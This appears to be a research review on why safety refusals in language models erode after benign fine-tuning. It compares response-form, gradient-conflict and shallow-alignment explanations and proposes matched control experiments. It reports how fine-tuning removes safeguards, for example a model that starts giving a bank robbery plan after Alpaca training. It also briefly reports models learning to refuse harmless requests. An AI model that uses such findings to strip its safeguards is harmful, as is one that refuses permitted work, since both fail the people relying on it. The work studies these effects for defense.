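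It is hard to say which of these runs resembles ordinary use. To decide, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose that researchers fine-tune on a task with checkable answers, choose the settings that work best for that task, and measure safety in the resulting model, since that is the model someone would use. Alpaca has no standard measure of success, so researchers who use it alone can make the training as gentle or as harsh as they like.

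In the paper's own experiments, which trained adapters on four small assistants, safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end of training, when both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start. The smallest Llama, however, became less safe on average.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement problem. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, a model may respond to a harmful request with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe, so some of the measured loss of safety was actually a loss of capability. Guo and colleagues' 100-example models were probably too coherent for this to explain much. The problem is more of a concern for the fully trained Llama models after 5,000 examples, whose MMLU scores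 were close to chance.

Chance also affects the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent. Variation of that size can't account for a rise from zero to 85.7 percent, but it could easily change which of two behaviors appears to erode first if they erode at similar rates.

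### What the curvature figures measure

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility of refusals by their geometry. For each of 100 safety examples, they calculated the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of the target refusal, which records how that probability responds to a small change in each weight. They did the same for 100 science questions and their correct answers. Averaging the products of these gradients gives an estimate of the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in the model:

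$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},\qquad R(1)=\frac{\sum_b \lambda_{b,1}}{\sum_b\sum_{j=1}^{64}\lambda_{b,j}}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_{b,j}$ is the sensitivity of matrix $b$ along its $j$th most sensitive direction. $R(1)$ is therefore the share of the measured sensitivity that lies along the most sensitive direction in each matrix. It was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for science answers. In one of the last layers, the gap was wider, with 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for science answers.

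Both figures come from the starting assistant, before any of the added training, so the model at least is the same. But concentration depends on how alike the target answers are. Suppose every gradient has a part in common with all the others, making up a share $s$ of its squared length, and a private part perpendicular to everything else. With 100 examples, one eigenvalue is $s+(1-s)/100$ and the other 99 are $(1-s)/100$, which gives

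$$R(1)=\frac{s+0.01(1-s)}{s+0.64(1-s)}.$$

In this simplified model, the two measurements correspond to $s$ of about 0.37 for refusals and 0.18 for science answers. Unlike science answers, refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases. So the comparison may show that refusals resemble one another, in line with the response-form account, and provide little evidence about safety as a subject.

Guo and colleagues also report that after the 100 harmless examples, curvature in the last layer's output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science. They treat this sharpening as the mechanism of the collapse, but it could partly be a result of the collapse. They estimate curvature from gradients on fixed target answers, and these gradients grow when the model gives the targets less probability. For a choice between two tokens, the squared gradient with respect to the target's score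 is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the target's probability. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.967, the squared gradient rises about 11-fold. A model that is losing its refusals would therefore show sharper curvature for them whatever the cause. This doesn't explain why curvature in the middle layers kept falling, so the last layers do seem to differ in some way.

A causal test also points to the last layer, but it is not very informative. Guo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer state with the one from before fine-tuning, which restored 96.9 percent of the model's preference for refusing. The model computes its next token from that state, so replacing it was bound to restore most of the old behavior.

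### Formatting, length and refusals

*CapTrack* is a much broader study, with seven assistants of 4 to 80 billion weights, legal and medical training data, and 52 metrics. The instruction fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from the target domain. The table gives the average change after legal training, as a percentage of each assistant's original score.

| Behavior | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
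|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bullets, tables and similar formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Length and elaboration of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Coverage of the relevant points | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Instruction following | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

The loss of refusals was smaller, between 1.1 percent (Qwen) and 7.1 percent (Llama), but this doesn't show that refusals are more durable, because those numbers come from preference optimization, a milder method. In a comparison that matched the data size, domain and learning rate, instruction fine-tuning reduced scores by 12.7 percent on average and preference optimization by about 2.5 percent. *CapTrack*'s text gives no number for refusals after instruction fine-tuning, but it describes style and elaboration as the area of strongest behavioral drift, which implies that refusals changed less.

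The comparison is fairer with preference optimization, where answer length fell by up to 6.7 percent, almost the same as the largest loss of refusals. We would expect this similarity if further training easily erodes post-trained behavior in general, not just safety behavior.

However, measuring a loss as a percentage of the original score can mislead, because the same drop looks larger when the score started lower. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of unsafe requests and uses tables in 20 percent of its answers. If further training lowers these to 88 and 12 percent, the losses are similar in points (7 and 8), but *CapTrack*'s scale would show them as 7 and 40 percent. *CapTrack* lists this as a limitation when comparing models, but it applies just as much to comparing behaviors and could account for a good part of the gap between formatting and refusals.

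The scale also doesn't measure retention, the share of post-training's effect that remains, because it leaves out how the base model behaved. If the base model in this example used tables in 5 percent of its answers, post-training added 15 points and 7 remain, so retention is 47 percent. If it refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, post-training added 50 points and 43 remain, so retention is 86 percent. Table use still looks more fragile, but its loss is now less than four times the loss in refusals, compared with more than five times on the original scale.

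### How the strength of training can change the order

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, they used a learning rate 50 times the one in *CapTrack*. This difference, together with the way researchers score refusals, could reverse the order in which behaviors appear to erode.

A model either refuses or doesn't, so a small shift in its preferences may change nothing that a test can detect, while a slightly larger one may change almost every answer. Suppose a model's preference for refusing harmful requests has a margin of between 1 and 2 on some scale, while its preference for correct answers to science questions has margins spread evenly from 0 to 10. A shift of 0.5 against both preferences removes no refusals and 5 percent of the correct science answers. A shift of 2 against both removes all the refusals but only 20 percent of the correct science answers. A continuous measure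 such as answer length would register even the smaller shift.

Weak training would then appear to leave refusals intact, as in *CapTrack*, and strong training would appear to damage them more than other behaviors, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has measured these margins for refusals and a control behavior side by side. But the possibility makes a collapse in the refusal rate weak evidence of how far the underlying preference has moved.

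### When the new data oppose the old behavior

The studies also used different data, which is where the opposition account comes in. Every harmless example rewards answering, and some of this effect carries over to harmful requests because they are phrased much like other requests. For a small step of plain gradient descent on one example, the effect on a refusal is

$$\Delta\log p(r\mid h)\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla\log p(r\mid h)\cdot\nabla\log p(a\mid x).$$

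Here $r$ is the refusal, $h$ the harmful request, $x$ and $a$ the harmless request and its answer, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the product of the two gradients is negative, learning the answer weakens the refusal. The damage is small when the learning rate is low, when the model already finds the answer likely (which makes its gradient small), or when the harmless request is so different from the harmful one that the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Optimizers used in practice rescale each step, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

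The best evidence on how the kind of request in the training data affects refusal comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained adapters on seven assistants using five harmless datasets, with three random seeds each and the same number of examples from each dataset. They counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Refusal weakened in all 21 runs with Alpaca and 18 of 21 with Dolly, both datasets of general instructions, and in 15 of 21 with instructions about code. It weakened in only three runs with school mathematics, all on OLMo 2 13B, and in none with medical exam questions.

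For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused when asked for instructions on robbing a bank. It still refused after training on mathematics, but after the same amount of training on Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

*CapTrack* reports a result in the same direction. Replacing the legal data with an equal amount of general instruction data made the models refuse fewer unsafe requests, though their answers lost less coverage.

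These results rule out a crude version of the opposition account, in which any training in answering questions erodes refusals, because mathematics solutions and medical exam answers always answer the question. Refusals seem to erode when the training requests resemble the harmful ones, as open-ended instructions to write or explain something do.

A rival explanation is that training on general instructions changes the model more. Cao and colleagues found some evidence for this by training linear probes on each original assistant to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applying them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. At the last position before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with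 87 percent in the others. A control probe, which detected only whether a request was long, also lost more in the models with weakened refusals, keeping 58 percent compared with 72 percent in the others.

So the instruction data caused more change of every kind at that position. But the difference was much larger for harmfulness (49 points) than for length (14 points), which a general disturbance doesn't explain. The probes also show that the models still contained information about which requests were harmful, although a probe can't show whether a model uses that information.

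These runs also show the threshold effect. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the gap before the answer had shrunk to half its original size an eighth of the way through training, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The gap ended at 45 percent of its original size.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the Alpaca and Dolly questions, once with the datasets' own answers (people wrote Dolly's, and an older OpenAI model generated Alpaca's) and once with answers the Llama model had written. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less, and one pass of this training on the Dolly questions made the model slightly safer. Both sets of answers train the model to answer requests, so this result also contradicts the crude version. It fits the formula, since the model already assigns its own answers high probability.

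Guo and colleagues' test of gradient conflict is also compatible with a larger role for conflict than their conclusion suggests. In the model with 256 safety examples, training on the 100 least conflicting examples, as ranked by one method, gave an attack success rate of 54.2 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for a random 100. The other ranking method lowered the rate less in that model and not at all in the model with 10,000 safety examples. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety is lost, but avoiding it does not come close to preventing the loss.

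*CapTrack* reports one finding that counts against the idea that ordinary instruction data always discourages refusing. In one test, the models received long passages with the question at the end removed. After instruction fine-tuning, Gemma's rate of attempting a response fell by 54.9 percent and Llama's by 17.5 percent, because the models now tended to refuse. Perhaps instruction data discourages refusing only requests that the model could fulfill, or perhaps something in the legal data encouraged caution.

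### The same effect without safety

The formula isn't specific to safety. If $r$ is a long, formatted answer and the new data consist of short, plain ones, the product of the gradients should again be negative. *InstructReplay* describes such a case. Three small assistants learned new facts from answers of about 30 tokens, whereas their own answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Their median response on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, shrank from 190 words to 20, and their scores fell by 44.9 points on average. When asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote, one model replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." MMLU scores fell by 0.4 points. The experimenters didn't test refusals, so it isn't known whether those would have eroded even sooner.

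The remedy also fits the account, since the habit of following instructions survived when the training data included examples of it. When the training included the original model's own answers to general instructions, the average loss on IFEval was 2.6 points. Applying the same kind of constraint to the short factual answers hardly helped, and the loss was 43.3 points.

Safety as a subject isn't special under either the general account or the opposition account, but the opposition account predicts that the order in which behaviors are lost depends on the new data. Training on terse answers should remove formatting first, while training on well-formatted answers to open-ended requests should remove refusals first. The differences between datasets support the opposition account, though no study here has tried both kinds of data and compared both behaviors at equal strength.

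### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a model loses also depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen assistants on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured how far their average score on other tasks fell, including two safety tests. With supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's average fell by between 27.8 and 38.5 points, depending on the training task. With reinforcement learning, it fell by 3.4 points for one training task and did not fall for the other two, and the model learned general knowledge and the puzzles better than it did with supervised fine-tuning.

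Their explanation starts from what each method minimizes. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over answers and $\pi^*$ the ideal one. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, a measure of mismatch averaged over the ideal answers, so it forces the model to give probability to text it might never write on its own. Reinforcement learning in effect minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is averaged over the model's own answers, so training mostly reweights what the model already does.

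The reinforcement-like method doesn't always preserve more old knowledge than the other method. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task, the reinforcement-like method lost slightly more. It lost less when the model had two bell curves, because it could move one and leave the other in place. Chen and colleagues think real models are more like the two-curve case.

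They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which made little difference in most cases, and tried a simpler form of reinforcement learning, with which the model learned less but forgot similarly little. Reinforcement learning therefore probably causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own, up-to-date answers. Fraser and colleagues' result with self-written answers supports this. However, when Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training began, it still forgot a great deal. It forgot much less when they generated new answers at the start of each pass.

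Their most useful figures for comparing behaviors come from AlpacaEval, a conversation test in which a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. The Llama assistant won 41.6 percent of these comparisons before further training. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction following reduced this to 23.5 percent, on general knowledge to 11.6 percent, and on arithmetic puzzles to zero. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks left it between 41.2 and 43.1 percent. They didn't test a base model, but it would probably win almost none. If so, the assistant kept about 56, 28 and 0 percent of its gain from post-training after supervised fine-tuning on the three tasks. Good conversation is a product of post-training, and in the worst case it was lost as completely as any refusals.

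Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning is the cause of the forgetting. They repeated the worst case for Llama 3.1 8B, training on general knowledge, with a different learning rate and batch size. The model learned more than in Chen and colleagues' supervised run, did as well on the new task as with reinforcement learning, and lost essentially none of its other abilities. On a tool-use task with Qwen, gentler settings lowered the score on the new skill by about one point but reduced the loss on old skills by more than nine points.

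Their measure of old abilities averages nine categories, including instruction following, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts. The training data reward answering just as much under the gentle settings as under the harsh ones, so a conflict between the data and a behavior can't alone determine whether the behavior survives. Much of the forgetting in this literature may come from researchers choosing settings for the new task alone. *CapTrack* found less room for improvement through tuning. In its adapter experiments, a higher learning rate always improved legal skills more and damaged other abilities more. But even there the trade-off is gradual, which makes the total collapse of refusals after 100 examples look like one end of a range and not the normal result of further training.

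## Fixed refusals compared with other fixed responses

An assistant's refusals resemble one another much more than its other answers do. Zhang and colleagues gave the Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B assistants 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and looked at the first five words of each response. Among responses to harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared about 1 percent of the time, compared with more than 20 percent among responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

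Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stock refusal is an "outlier mode", a response that the original model would almost never write and that hardly depends on the request. A model would easily learn and lose such responses, whether or not they concerned safety.

### Learning a refusal and learning an arbitrary sentence

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a mix of harmless and harmful instructions, and varied the responses it was trained to give to the harmful ones. One version learned a fixed refusal, another learned a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the request, and a third learned "natural" responses, which address the particular request and explain what is wrong with it.

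The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 steps, and by then it also gave them almost word for word in response to harmful requests it had not trained on. Its natural responses matched their targets much less closely, but this means little because no model can reproduce the exact wording of an answer it has never seen. More usefully, the refusal had no advantage over the arbitrary sentence. In both cases the model only had to recognize a harmful request and recite a fixed sentence. The arbitrary sentence also works as a refusal, since reciting it to someone planning a fraud does not help them. The experiment therefore varies the wording of the reply but not the topic of the requests.

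Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each kind of target would change the model's weights at the start of training. On four harmful prompts, they calculated the gradient for the output layer, the last set of weights, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The table also gives the typical probability that the model assigned to each target token, calculated from the loss.

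| Target | Loss | Typical probability | Gradient norm | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 0.1% | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 0.1% | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 1.4% | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 29% | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The norm measures the gradient's overall strength. The exact wording of the fixed refusal was about as far from what the model would normally write as the arbitrary sentence was, and both produced gradient norms seven to eight times that of a natural response. The fixed refusal's gradient was also slightly more similar to the arbitrary sentence's than to the other refusal's, though a difference of 0.07 from four prompts is weak evidence.

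Unfamiliarity is not the only reason for the gap. For one token, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=(p-e_y)\,h^{\top},$$

where $h$ is the internal state, $p$ lists the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and $e_y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. An unlikely target makes this large. But different target tokens also pull in different directions, so averaging over a long and varied response shrinks the result. The average of 25 perpendicular gradients of equal length is a fifth as long as each of them, and the average of 400 is a twentieth as long. Natural responses are much longer than stock refusals, and Zhang and colleagues accept that these measurements can't separate length from familiarity.

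The gradients also reflect how the model learns a response rather than how it forgets one. Once the model has learned a stock refusal, the refusal is no longer unlikely, so its gradient is small. A behavior is plausibly less secure if the model had to change a lot to learn it. Sheikh's drilled model, with its enlarged adapter, provides some support for this, but the gradient norms don't establish it.

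### What survived 10,000 harmless examples

In their main test of forgetting, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The fixed refusals came from a pool of stock sentences. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, according to an automated judge, before and after the Alpaca fine-tuning. The middle column covers models trained on answers from the corresponding released assistant.

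| Base model | Fixed refusals | Released assistant's answers | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Natural responses left every model 16 to 19 points safer at the end, but all nine still gave harmful answers to most of the requests.

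Part of the final gap existed from the start. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose by more points with natural responses (29.9) than with fixed refusals (25.6). Retention is a fairer measure, but calculating it requires the base model's score from the same judge, which Zhang and colleagues don't give. If the base models had answered 90 percent of the requests harmfully, retention would be 37 percent for fixed refusals and 51 percent for natural responses in Qwen, 5 and 25 percent in Mistral, and 21 and 54 percent in Llama. Other base rates would change these numbers, but retention would be higher for natural responses with any of them.

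The middle column allows a cleaner comparison. Models trained on the released assistants' answers started only 3 to 6 points safer than those trained on fixed refusals but finished 11 to 13 points safer. So the form of the response seems to affect how much safety survives, even when the responses aren't specially written.

Response length could also explain this result. In the Llama experiment, the natural training responses averaged 117 words, while the refusals from the model with fixed targets averaged 17. With the same number of examples, the natural condition contained about seven times as much safety text. According to Ji and colleagues' theory, a larger dataset should survive further training better whatever it is about, so the general account predicts the same result if dataset size is measured in text instead of examples. Length is less of a problem for the middle column, where the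 model's refusals averaged 26 words.

The advantage of natural responses also appeared when the further training was on school mathematics. Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6 to 16.2 percent with fixed refusals and from 67.7 to 34.2 percent with natural responses. Both final rates were below the untrained base model's 43 percent. However, the measure counts any response that doesn't provide the harmful content as a refusal, and a base model often fails to answer at all, so the mathematics training may have lowered the rates simply by making the models better at answering.

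Training on mathematics did surprisingly large damage here, given that Cao and colleagues found it rarely weakened refusals in released assistants. But these refusals came from just 1,000 examples, and the further training continued on the same adapter. Refusals trained this lightly may be a poor model of those that developers put far more effort into.

The form of the response mattered much less with preference optimization. Using more natural and helpful safe responses in the preference pairs lowered the final rate of harmful responses by only 2 to 4 points in three assistants. In Mistral, the rate rose from 0.1 to 75.4 percent with the standard pairs and from 0.2 to 71.3 percent with the natural ones. Differences this small could be due to chance, since Cao and colleagues found that repeating a fine-tuning run with another random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points, and once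 by 26. The standard pairs also didn't use stock refusals, so the two kinds of response differed less in form to begin with.

### Does likelihood predict survival?

If unlikely responses are the fragile ones, then the original model's perplexity on the responses should predict the increase in harmfulness. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Perplexity correlated with the increase in harmfulness at between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three settings, but at only 0.28 across all of them, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. Below a perplexity of about 3, further reductions brought little benefit.

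The correlations may also overstate the support for the hypothesis. One version of Llama, trained to return to a stock refusal after an answer had started badly, had a low perplexity of 3.6. Further fine-tuning raised its harmful rate by less than 5 points, but the rate was already 77 percent, so the model had little safety left to lose. Models like this strengthen the correlation without showing that likely responses survive further fine-tuning.

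A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt from one assistant, kept the safe ones, and varied only which of them preference optimization favored. Further fine-tuning raised the harmful rate from 14.8 to 58.6 percent when they picked the response with the lowest perplexity, from 11.9 to 61.0 percent when they picked at random, and from 12.9 to 65.8 percent when they picked the highest perplexity. This order matches the hypothesis, and the models started out almost equally safe. But the choice of response changed the final rate by about 7 points, while further fine-tuning raised the rate by more than 40 points in every model.

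### The test that is missing

If stock refusals are fragile because they are stock sentences, then further fine-tuning should remove the arbitrary sentence just as quickly. The argument depends on this comparison, which Zhang and colleagues did not make in their main experiments or appendices. They tested how fast the model learned the arbitrary sentence and how strongly training on it affected the weights, but not how fast the model forgot it. Their results therefore support the likeness between refusals and other fixed sentences only for learning.

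If the arbitrary sentence lasted much longer than the refusal, something about refusing itself would have to explain the difference. If the sentence disappeared as fast as the refusal, this would favor the response-form account over the safety-specific one. But it would also fit the opposition account, because reciting a sentence withholds an answer just as refusing does.

Work on fingerprinting offers a partial substitute. A fingerprint is a secret prompt paired with an unusual reply, which a developer trains into a model to recognize copies of it later. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 24,576 such pairs into Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, the same dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. Some replies were random tokens. Others came from just outside the set of most likely tokens, so they were uncommon,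 with an average probability of 1.4 percent, but still sensible, and these survived the fine-tuning better.

This is the effect Zhang and colleagues describe, but in a task unrelated to safety. However, each prompt had its own one-token reply, so the model was memorizing pairs, not giving one reply to a whole class of requests. Older work suggests that the prompt also matters. According to *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), models struggled to recall pairs with short triggers after extensive fine-tuning, but pairs written as instructions persisted.

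### A few tokens deep

Stock refusals also concentrate safety behavior at the start of the response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 2 7B chat began 96 percent of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared the chat model's token-by-token predictions with the base model's on a set of harmful answers, and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

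The base models needed little more than a refusal opening to appear safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions on its own, 16.4 percent when its response had to begin with "I cannot", and 2.1 percent when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the corresponding figures were 85.4, 8.7 and 1.0 percent. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a sentence that begins with an apology tends to continue.

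Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use this to explain why training stays near the start. If the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal once it has begun, the later tokens have little to teach it. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta\rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

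at those positions, where $C$ limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. With $\epsilon=0.02$ the bound is $0.2C$. But the probabilities they measured were only around 0.5, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is $C$, which is no real restriction. Lyu and colleagues say themselves that the measurements support a softer version of the assumption. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

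The proof applies to any response whose opening settles most of what follows, whether or not it concerns safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the concentration to the token-by-token loss that supervised fine-tuning and preference methods share. The depth can also change with the form of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that has to write an assessment before it decides whether to refuse, and training changed its predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision.

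### Ordinary alignment is shallow too

Researchers noticed the same pattern in ordinary answers before they named it in refusals. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked how the base model ranked each token in the Llama 2 assistant's answers to 1,000 varied instructions. The base model ranked the assistant's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with apologies and safety warnings. The two models' predictions grew closer as the answer went on. Two other assistants, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, showed much the same shifts.

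So the rest of an assistant's manner is also only a few tokens deep, though refusals may still be an extreme case. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the difference between a base model and its assistant can be reproduced by changing only the output layer. They trained that layer to imitate the assistant's predictions and left the rest of the base model unchanged. The table shows the share of the assistant's improvement that this recovered, calculated from their scores.

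| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 100% | 100% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 94% | 67% |
| School mathematics | 53% | 62% |

In one example, the modified model used the assistant's step-by-step format to solve a shopping problem but added up the amounts incorrectly. Refusing requires no such calculation, so getting the opening right is nearly enough to produce a refusal.

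This supports Li and Kim's view that refusal is an unusually simple behavior. It isn't evidence that refusals are fragile, because Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the modified models further to see whether the superficial part of each skill disappeared first. Whether a skill counts as superficial also depends on the definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task well, and finds that a few kilobytes can be enough to adapt a pretrained model to mathematics, translation or instruction following, which makes mathematics superficial too by that standard.

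### Refusals lost as a side effect

Harmless data may also damage refusals by changing the model's stock openings, even without any conflict over whether to answer. Qi and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 chat gives very high probability to certain friendly openings in ordinary answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Datasets of dialogue summaries or database queries leave out such openings, so when they fine-tuned the model on this data, the largest gradients fell on the first few tokens. They suggest that these large early steps overwrite the friendly openings and disrupt the refusal openings too.

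Most of the increase in attack success came in the first ten steps of fine-tuning. With fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, it rose from 1.5 to 22.1 percent in ten steps and reached 25.5 percent after more than 600. With database queries, it was 13.6 percent after ten steps and 14.9 percent at the end.

A control in the same paper provides a better test. It increased the size of the training steps gradually over the first ten steps. In these runs, attack success after training on summaries was 23.4 percent with a normal start and 3.8 percent with a gradual one. After training on database queries, it was 15.4 and 3.3 percent. The models learned their new tasks equally well either way. The data rewarded answering just as much in both conditions, so the opposition account can't explain the difference by itself. The loss of refusals looks more like a side effect of large early steps. For these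 harmless datasets, the gradual start worked about as well as the training objective that Qi and colleagues designed to protect the first five tokens.

If they are right, "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" should disappear at least as fast as "I cannot". The friendly opening would be a nearly ideal control, since it is a stock phrase the same model learned in post-training and it has no connection with harm. But they report only the gradients, not how often the opening survived.

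### The response-form account

On the response-form account, a trained behavior is easy to lose if the original model was unlikely to give the response, the same response is used for many different requests, and the behavior depends entirely on the first few tokens. Stock refusals have all of these features, but so would a stock reply to cooking questions. Even a fixed phrase with no words of refusal can lead a model to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that putting "Thank you for asking!" before every safety explanation in the training data made models refuse more harmless requests, apparently because they came to associate the phrase with refusing.

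The safety-specific account does not easily explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, because the amount of safety that survived depended on the wording even though the topic stayed the same. The simplest form of the general account does not easily explain them either, since the models had the same number of safety examples, equally late and with the same method. The general account can explain the results if safety training is measured by the amount of text instead of the number of examples, and no experiment has yet ruled that out. The safety-specific account could also explain part of the results if harmful topics made a stock reply more fragile than it would otherwise be, but only a test of the same refusals on a harmless topic could show this.

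Form can't be the whole explanation either. Models with natural, varied and specific responses still lost much of their safety, with the harmful rate rising by 26 to 60 points. In *CapTrack*, instruction fine-tuning eroded formatting and elaboration most, and these behaviors run through an entire answer and differ from one request to the next. Evidently a behavior can fade without being a stock phrase, so form better explains why some refusals outlast others than why post-trained habits are lost at all.

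## Experiments that would separate the explanations

None of the comparisons so far changed the topic of a refusal while keeping its wording, its training and the later data the same. Without such a comparison, we can't distinguish the safety-specific explanation from the other explanations.

Research that uses probes to read a model's internal activity faced a similar problem. If a probe accurately labels words as nouns or verbs, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the labels itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing the same probe on a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label. The probe can do well on this task only by learning the labels itself, so the relevant measure is selectivity, the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control.

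If further training removes 70 percent of a model's refusals, that result is evidence about safety behavior in particular only when compared with how much the same training weakens a similar behavior unrelated to safety.

The choice of control matters a lot, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so a probe can do well on the control just by memorizing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.5 percent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A control that differs from the real task in several respects can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

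### Five behaviors, trained alike

Developers rarely publish how they taught an assistant to refuse, so the experiment should begin with a base model. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) did this for safety alone, by training a model on general instructions mixed with different amounts of safety data. A matched experiment would make five copies of one base model and train them all on the same general instructions. Each copy would also get the same number of examples of one behavior:

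- refusing harmful requests with a few stock sentences;
- refusing a harmless topic, such as cooking, with the same sentences;
- a fixed format on a cue, such as a table whenever the request mentions a country;
- a persona, such as a gruff voice in every answer;
- a newly taught skill, such as arithmetic with an invented operation.

| Control | Shared with the harmful refusals | Different |
|---|---|---|
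| Topic-swapped refusal | Amount of training, wording, length, withholding of an answer | Topic |
| Format on a cue | Amount of training, dependence on the type of request | Topic; the model gives a full answer that varies with the request |
| Persona | Amount of training | Topic; no trigger, and the behavior runs through every answer |
| New skill | Amount of training | Topic; the base model can't already do it |

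"Amount of training" covers the number of examples, the number of steps and the distance from the base model, $\lVert W_{\text{post}}-W_0\rVert$. The two kinds of refusal should nearly match on all three without special effort. The other behaviors probably won't, because a new skill may require larger changes to the weights than a table does. Forcing the distances to match would leave some behaviors better learned than others. It would be safer to match the steps in one set of runs and the distance in another, and to trust only conclusions that hold in both.

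The topic-swapped refusal is the best control because it leaves the fewest explanations open. If refusals of harmful requests disappear faster than refusals of cooking requests, the difference can't come from their stock wording or from withholding an answer, since both kinds of refusal share those features.

The later training data could still confound the comparison. A general instruction dataset may well contain recipes but is unlikely to contain help with fraud, so it would train the model directly against the cooking refusals and only indirectly against refusals of harmful requests. The experimenters would have to remove cooking from the later data. They should also repeat the experiment with several harmless topics chosen at random, since any single topic may be unusually easy to recognize or unusually close to the later data.

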